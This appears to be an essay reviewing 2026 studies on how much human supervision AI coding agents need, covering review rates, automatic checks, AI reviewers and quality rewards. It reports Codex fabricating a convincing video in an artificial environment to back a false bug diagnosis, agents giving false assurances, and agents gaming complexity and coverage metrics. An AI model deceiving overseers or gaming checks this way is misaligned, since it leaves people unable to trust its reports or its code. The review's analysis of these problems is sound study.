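*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got such a review. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. The review rate was below 30% among accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk.

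These rates are a rough guide to supervision, because a formal review may be a quick glance, and an author who gets no review may have read every line of the agent's code. Developers can also use AI without leaving a trace. But the low rate for bulk submissions makes sense if agents can produce changes faster than other people are willing to read them.

### Fewer corrections at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's staff step in less and less. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

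The rate at which staff corrected Claude, redirected it or took over mid-task had been falling steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two or three days. Detailed instructions weren't necessary, partly because Claude could test whether the crashes had stopped.

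A Claude model classified a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic gives no figure for how often people agreed with these classifications.

Even a perfect judge would have trouble with this definition, because when an engineer doesn't correct an agent, the work may be good or the engineer may not have looked closely. Someone who merges eight times as much code has less time to check each line. If the agent duplicates a function and the engineer doesn't notice, the session can still count as a success. The falling rate of corrections is therefore good evidence that Claude more often gives engineers what they asked for, but weaker evidence that the code is easy to maintain.

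Anthropic's evidence on maintainability is the opinion of its engineers, who didn't fully agree. Many thought Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and roughly as good by the time of the article. Anthropic expects it to become better within a year. These engineers know the codebase well, but they work for the company that sells Claude, and the article includes no blind comparison of the code.

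One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and they realize how little they know about what they have been doing. An engineer who looks only at results can work very fast until something fails, but then has to understand the code.

The 76% success rate also means that about one open-ended task in four didn't clearly succeed without correction. In a supervised session, the engineer can identify and fix those tasks. If the agent works unsupervised, the rate may stay the same, but the team needs another way to tell the failures from the successes.

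### Harder reviews at a larger company

Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, had more direct evidence about finished code. They followed 3.52 million code changes between April 2025 and April 2026 at a large company that the paper doesn't name, though its authors work at Google. The company's tools record as code is written whether AI or a person produced it, so the researchers didn't have to guess. AI's share of the code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69% over the year.

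The quality comparisons cover only C++. Changes written by AI got 1.92 times as many blocking threads as those written by humans. Blocking threads are discussions the author has to settle before the company accepts the change. The AI changes also got 1.39 times as many comments and took 1.19 times as long to merge. At first sight, this contradicts the opinion at Anthropic that AI code is about as good as human code.

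However, these ratios don't account for the size of the changes. The median AI change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change, and a longer change gives reviewers more to object to. The number of objections per line could have been lower for AI. The AI code also came from both autocomplete tools and agents, across several generations of models. The study therefore shows that each AI change made more work for reviewers, but not that current agents write worse code than people.

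The company later reverted AI changes at about 0.9 times the rate of human ones. Serious errors may therefore have been rare in the code that passed review and automatic checks. But by early 2026, processor time had grown about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written functions, and memory use had grown about 8% more. AI code relied more on its own loops and less on the company's optimised libraries, and it more often copied data unnecessarily.

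Tran and colleagues checked whether less of this inefficient code remained after longer reviews or more rounds of review. They found no clear correlation, and they conclude that reviewers struggle to catch such faults however much effort they put in. That may be right, since a needless copy looks much like a necessary one and the program gives the correct answer either way. But reviewers probably spend longer on difficult changes, which could hide a benefit of careful review.

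### More code than reviewers can handle

Supervision takes time, and companies don't get more reviewers when they buy coding agents. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) repeats the headline of an October 2026 Ars Technica report on a study of more than 700 firms.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. The researchers could therefore compare changes at firms that had adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that hadn't. The comparison is convincing only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tools.

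After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete in their project-tracking systems. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant. They found no sign that the tasks had become larger, a change that could have hidden an increase in output.

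The headline slightly overstates the result, because an increase of up to 12% is still possible. Even that would be well below the increase in code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), they updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. The figures above come from the August version.

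*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with data on more than 100,000 developers. Quartz (2026) reported that the latest tools increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A value this low means that the two mostly have to increase together.

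In a standard economic model with that elasticity, and with equal weight on AI effort (A) and human effort (H),

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%, because the human half of the formula doesn't change. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, so the model isn't confirmed by the fact that these numbers are close to the observed 20%.

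Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. This gives a company an incentive to review less, but none of these studies shows how less review would affect the code. Review may be delaying good changes for little benefit, or it may be why the reversion rate at the large company stayed low. We can't tell which from the number of finished tasks, because a team that merges poor code quickly will also finish more tasks until the resulting problems slow it down.

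### Changing the supervision and nothing else

The amount of supervision people give doesn't show how much an agent needs. Developers tend to watch more closely when a task is risky, so closely supervised work can turn out worse even if the supervision helped. Supervision can also look more helpful than it is, because careful developers may both supervise more and write better instructions. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary the supervision while keeping the tasks and the model the same.

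Tran and colleagues varied the feedback an agent received, although it came from a prompt rather than a supervisor. They chose 50 C++ functions with known inefficiencies, deleted the code inside them and had the agent rewrite it. One prompt contained no feedback, a second added general feedback, and a third added feedback about specific kinds of waste. The efficiency score was 1 if the new function ran more efficiently than the original, 0.5 if it was about equal and 0 if it was worse.

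| Feedback in the prompt | Warnings per function | Average efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| General | 1.22 | 0.34 |
| Specific | 1.12 | 0.39 |

Specific feedback helped, but it removed only about one warning in nine, and the average score stayed below 0.5. The researchers had prepared the feedback categories in advance from their study of common faults. A team could put the same advice in a context file, so the result is stronger evidence about better instructions than about supervision. The experiment didn't test whether it helps to have a supervisor respond to what the agent has just done.

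A direct test could randomly assign the same tasks to four groups. In one group, the agent would work alone. In the others, a person would approve its plan, review its finished change once, or do both. Other maintainers would then judge the code without knowing which group it came from, and a fresh agent would try to extend it. The review would also address METR's caveat that the agents in its study had no chance to revise their patches.

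The experiment would also need a group in which the agent writes a plan that nobody reads. On SlopCodeBench, telling the agent to plan first reduced structural erosion without any human involvement. If an unread plan worked as well as an approved one, the benefit would come from planning rather than from supervision.

Researchers could also collect the supervisors' comments and give them to a new agent at the start of the same task. If that agent does as well as the supervised one, the supervisors mainly supplied missing instructions, which a team might be able to write down for similar work. If it does worse, the timing of the comments also matters, and a longer context file is a poor substitute for a person who can respond during the work. The researchers should record how long each person spent, because a five-minute discussion of a plan may prevent more trouble than an hour of review,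 or almost none.

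## Which automatic checks can stand in for a supervisor

If an agent needs automatic checks, then instructions alone were not enough, but it can still work unsupervised if the checks catch what a supervisor would have caught.

### From a sentence to a blocked command

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that turns the sentences of a context file into checks. One example comes from the context file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, which tells agents never to use the command `npm run compile`. The project already has a process that recompiles the code whenever a file changes, and the forbidden command bypasses it. ContextCov handles the rule like this:

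1. It splits the file by its headings and records which headings each sentence falls under. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing", for instance, applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense on its own, here as "Block npm run compile commands".
3. The model decides whether the rule concerns commands, patterns in the code, structure that a program can check, or a design principle that takes judgement. This rule concerns commands.
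4. A coding agent writes a short Python function that receives a command and decides whether to allow it. ContextCov accepts the function only if it runs without errors in a trial, and developers can read and edit it.
5. ContextCov puts a small program, also called `npm`, where the computer will find it before the real one.

When the agent tries to run `npm run compile`, the substitute program runs the check, refuses the command, prints the rule and suggests looking at the output of the existing process instead. The agent reads this like any other error message and tries something else. If the check allows a command, the substitute passes it on to the real `npm`. For rules about code, ContextCov examines the files themselves, and for rules about structure, it builds a map of which files import which.

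The system interprets unclear rules strictly. For example, given the rule "Use pnpm", it blocks three rival tools everywhere, even if the developer only meant one folder. Sharma argues that a false alarm is better than a missed violation because a developer can correct the rule. In an autonomous run, though, no developer can correct it until the work is over.

### What the checks achieved

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from 12 Python repositories, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. One comparison agent had only the context file, and another also got comments from a critic, Claude Opus 4.5, which compared each patch with the file. The critic and ContextCov could each give up to five rounds of feedback.

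| Set-up | Patches with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Context file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Context file and critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Context file and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures favour ContextCov because they count violations using its own checks. Its agent had seen the results of those checks while working, and the other two hadn't. The checks are also sometimes wrong. People reviewed 384 violations reported in existing code and confirmed only 83%. The rules may have been unusually easy to check, too, since a model had compiled the context files from the projects' documentation and the settings of their checking tools.

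The critic's 50.3% is doubtful. The paper reports 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations for that agent, whether its work was evaluated by the checks or by the critic. Two such different methods are unlikely to produce identical results, so one pair of numbers may be an error.

The results for solved tasks are more reliable because they come from the benchmark's own tests. ContextCov's agent solved 22 tasks that the agent with only the context file failed, and failed 9 that the other solved, a statistically significant difference. The extra rounds of work could explain part of the gain, but the critic's agent also had extra rounds and did no better than the agent without feedback. Enforcing these rules therefore doesn't seem to have made the code less likely to work.

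### A rule that resists the process

The same Visual Studio Code file has a rule against one component using another's storage keys, the names under which a program saves its data. Suppose an agent has to make the editor remember a user's preferences, some of which the terminal component already saves. Reading the terminal's saved data directly would work, but the new feature would break as soon as someone changed how the terminal stores that data.

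Turning this rule into a program would require defining what counts as a storage key, which component owns each key and which uses are legitimate. A map of imports doesn't help, because code can read saved data without importing anything from the terminal. ContextCov therefore gives the rule and the changed code to a language model. Since the model may be wrong, ContextCov uses its verdict to warn a person rather than to block the change. About one in eight checks in the experiment worked this way.

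"Ensure a clean architecture" is harder still. A model might turn it into a ban on files that import each other, but a codebase can satisfy that ban and still be badly organized. Sharma points out that the developer could read the check and see how the model had understood "clean". That would help the developer write a better rule.

### Trimming a patch after it works

A tool can also repair a fault instead of reporting it. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) does this for overlong patches. It first compares the successful patches of 28 automatic repair systems with the developers' own fixes. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers did. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for small patches did no better than systems without that instruction. The first group changed 209% more lines than the developers, and the second changed 191% more. This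 is only weak evidence that the instruction doesn't work, because the systems differed in many other ways.

Luo and colleagues then trained a small model, RECAP, to shorten finished patches. It reads the issue, the relevant code and the patch, and writes a replacement. It can restructure code as well as delete lines, and in one case it turned four nearly identical `if` blocks into a single loop.

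Across four repair systems, RECAP cut the average excess from 242% to 4%. Most of the drop came from one system, SWE-agent, whose patches had changed nearly eight times as many lines as the developers' fixes. The net change in solved tasks was small, between −4 and +24 out of 500, because RECAP broke some correct patches while repairing faulty ones. Per system, it repaired 23 to 43 faulty patches and broke 19 to 28 correct ones, or about 5% to 11% of the patches that had worked.

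One safeguard is to run the tests and keep the original patch if the shorter one fails. With this check, each system solved 23 to 42 more tasks than before, and the patches were still only 19% larger than the developers' on average. However, Luo and colleagues used the same tests that graded the tasks, so shortening a patch couldn't lose a solved task. A team has only its existing tests, which may miss a case that the shorter patch drops.

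The training was important. When Luo and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger general model, to do the same trimming, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks.

### Asking agents to improve the code

Length is only one part of quality. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 188 tasks that consisted solely of improving existing Python code without changing what it did, for example by simplifying its logic or handling errors better. The tasks came from changes that real projects had merged. The grading program first checked whether the code still did the same thing. It then measured the change in the share of 92 quality rules, such as a limit on nesting, that the code satisfied.

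The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, preserved the code's function in 70.0% of its valid attempts. Codex did so in 64.8%, and the three versions of a simpler agent, mini-SWE-agent, in only 5% to 12%. These are poor results for work that was supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. Some of the failures may have been harmless, though, because a version could fail a check without being wrong. The researchers wrote the checks for each task and confirmed that the developers' versions passed, but other correct versions could differ from those.

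On the 14 rules for logic, agents improved the code by an average of 0.0 to 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the developers. Satisfying one more rule adds about seven points, so the developers' average amounts to roughly one more rule in every five tasks, and the best agent came very close to that. The failures to preserve function are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to run an automatic clean-up overnight and merge the result without reading it.

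### A second agent as reviewer

An agent's report on its own work is weak evidence, though it is the easiest check to get. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had caused a bug. Codex named one and supplied a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it, but it had made the video in an artificial environment built to produce that result. False assurances were also common in HANDBOOK.md.

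A separate agent can at least start from the code rather than from the first agent's account of it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of each case classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could run commands and write their own tests, and each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort.

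| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low, medium, high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

Suppose 600 patches arrive and 100 are wrong, which is about the error rate among Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests. At high effort, Opus would reject about 55 of the wrong patches and 29 of the 500 correct ones, raising the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. That improvement is worth the price of about 12 cents per review, but about 45 wrong patches would still be accepted.

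The true error rates could be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been right. Opus rejected 6% of the correct patches, but that is only two patches. It seemed to rely on its memory of Django's official fix in 107 of its 270 reviews, and in those it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others, so the results might differ on a private codebase. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose tool has an agent review every change, so they had little reason to make reviewers look bad.

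Other studies also found that AI reviewers make many errors. In *CR-Bench-v2* by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), the best reviewing agents found only about a third of the known defects in pull requests. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that older models often rejected correct code, and more often when the prompt asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Those models had to judge the code without running it, which may be one reason for the false rejections.

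These experiments tested whether a reviewer can tell working code from broken code, and Shen and colleagues told their reviewers not to reject a patch for its style or complexity. So we can't tell from the error rates whether a second agent would object to sixty lines that duplicate `add_days`. Models do check for such problems in FrontierCode, but they use criteria that a maintainer wrote for each task.

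### Heavy testing instead of review

Luu is comfortable shipping code that nobody has reviewed, provided the testing is good enough. Luu draws on years at Centaur, a processor design company that had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers, and roughly 1,000 machines constantly generating and running tests. Centaur didn't review code by default, yet it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

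Most of Centaur's tests were randomised. An engineer writes a program that generates inputs and checks a property that should always hold, instead of writing down one input and its expected result. For the library, the program could generate 100,000 loan dates and check that each due date is exactly 21 days later. This can expose a leap-year mistake that nobody thought to test for. Running new tests all day also finds more bugs than rerunning the same tests for every change.

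This is one former employee's account of a hardware company, though Luu reports that the method has since worked on every kind of software that sceptics suggested. The bigger objection is that tests constrain only what the code does. The sixty-line `due_date` function would pass all 100,000 of those tests. Centaur's designers presumably cared about structure even when no test required it, but an agent may not produce good structure without pressure. Luu warns that when agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything unconstrained gets worse quickly.

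The method also needs people to direct the agents. Luu finds that models write poor tests by default, and that even their randomised tests miss basic cases without direction. Agents left alone for several days still do some useful work, but much less than when Luu checks on them daily. Luu roughly estimates that testing took about 55% of the total effort at Centaur. The method moves human work from reading code to designing tests, which may be worthwhile because a test generator keeps checking every later change.

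Dropping review before the tests are that strong is risky. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert reviewed agents' patches for LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, and found that more than 60% of the best agent's patches that had passed the tests were invalid.

### Whether worse code is a choice

Willison, in *AI should help us produce better code*, argues that "shipping worse code with agents is a choice". Many of the fixes for technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) are simple but take too long, such as renaming a concept throughout a program or merging two functions that do nearly the same thing. An agent can make these fixes while the developer works on something else. If the library's developer notices that `due_date` duplicates `add_days`, replacing the sixty lines takes one short request, so there is little excuse for leaving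 them in.

But somebody has to notice the duplication and judge the repair. In Willison's process, a person reviews each clean-up as a pull request and throws away the bad ones. The results of SWE-NFI suggest that this review is necessary, and where review is already the bottleneck, every clean-up makes the queue longer. Willison makes a good case that teams using agents don't have to accept worse code, but his process for preventing it includes a supervisor.

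### When the score improves more than the code

A program could detect the problem and request the clean-up. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested this by measuring the code after each turn in which an agent changed it. The agent then received a list of the functions it had just changed that had a cyclomatic complexity above 6, and was asked to bring them under that limit. A control group got the same general reminders without measurements.

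On SlopCodeBench, the feedback almost eliminated structural erosion. GPT-6 Luna's erosion score was 0.70 in the control group and less than 0.01 with the feedback. Average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, whereas the anti-slop prompt had lowered erosion at the start but mostly failed to slow its growth. The share of hidden tests passed didn't change detectably, although the results don't rule out a small loss when this feedback was combined with reports on test coverage. For Claude Haiku 5.5, most of the benefit came from the repeated reminders, which lowered erosion by 0.38. The measurements lowered it by another 0.05.

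An agent can reduce erosion just by splitting functions, so Chapados and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from splitting. They moved the code of functions used only once back to where it was used, then measured both groups again. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference between the groups remained on SlopCodeBench. On a second benchmark, Commit0, 3% to 46% remained.

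So most of the improvement in the score came from moving code into new functions. Some of the improvement was real, since total branching on SlopCodeBench also fell by 14% to 21%, and a few small, well-named functions can be easier to read than one large one. On Commit0, however, two of these three models had almost as much branching as before.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. When nobody is trying to lower a complexity score, a low score is a fair sign of simple code, because simple code tends to score low. But an agent that keeps editing until the score falls can use any edit that lowers it, and the easiest one may not make the code simpler. Similarly, an agent told that its tests must run every line can write tests that do so without checking the results. Improving one score can also make another worse. When Chapados and colleagues gave agents feedback only on test coverage,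 erosion on SlopCodeBench rose for three of the four models.

Agents don't always take the shortcut. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent used a maintainability score to improve code, and the result was measured with the same score. The paper acknowledges that this inflates part of the gain, but a separate tool confirmed that the agent had made structural changes. The agent also stopped short of a perfect score when it judged that a remaining fault was inherent in the algorithm.

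A team can guard against gaming by judging the code with measures that the agent never sees. This works only for faults that some measure can detect, which excludes the differences in error handling that Patel and colleagues found.

### Rewarding quality in training

If models learned to write better code during training, teams would need fewer checks afterwards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of published methods, recommends passing tests as the main reward for models that fix software issues, supplemented by other signals. Code quality can be part of the reward. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum of four parts, one of which comes from Ruff, a program that looks for common errors and security problems.

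Rewarding quality alone would be a mistake, because an empty program produces no Ruff warnings. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code, reports that some models trained on a single quality score learned to write trivial code.

There is little evidence that gains carry over to measures the training didn't target. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any kind of quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Kadam therefore retested a selection of the methods against a simple baseline that used the same amount of computing, in which a model writes several versions of the code and a program picks the one with the best score. Training methods clearly beat this baseline only on the number of issues counted by the programs they had been optimised for. The same was true of a method that feeds a code checker's warnings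 back to the model, and a model acting as judge rated that method's code lower than the baseline's.

In a larger comparison of 66 techniques, 51 did better than a single attempt on the quality they targeted. Only one clearly beat picking the best of several attempts, no more than would be expected by chance. Much of the reported progress may therefore come from giving the model more tries.

RECAP had more encouraging results. Its training aimed at shorter patches, and cyclomatic complexity also fell. But a version trained only to imitate short patches cut too much, and the average number of solved tasks fell from 325 to 276. A second stage of training, which taught the model to prefer the developers' patches to its own, raised the average to 332 and shortened the patches further.
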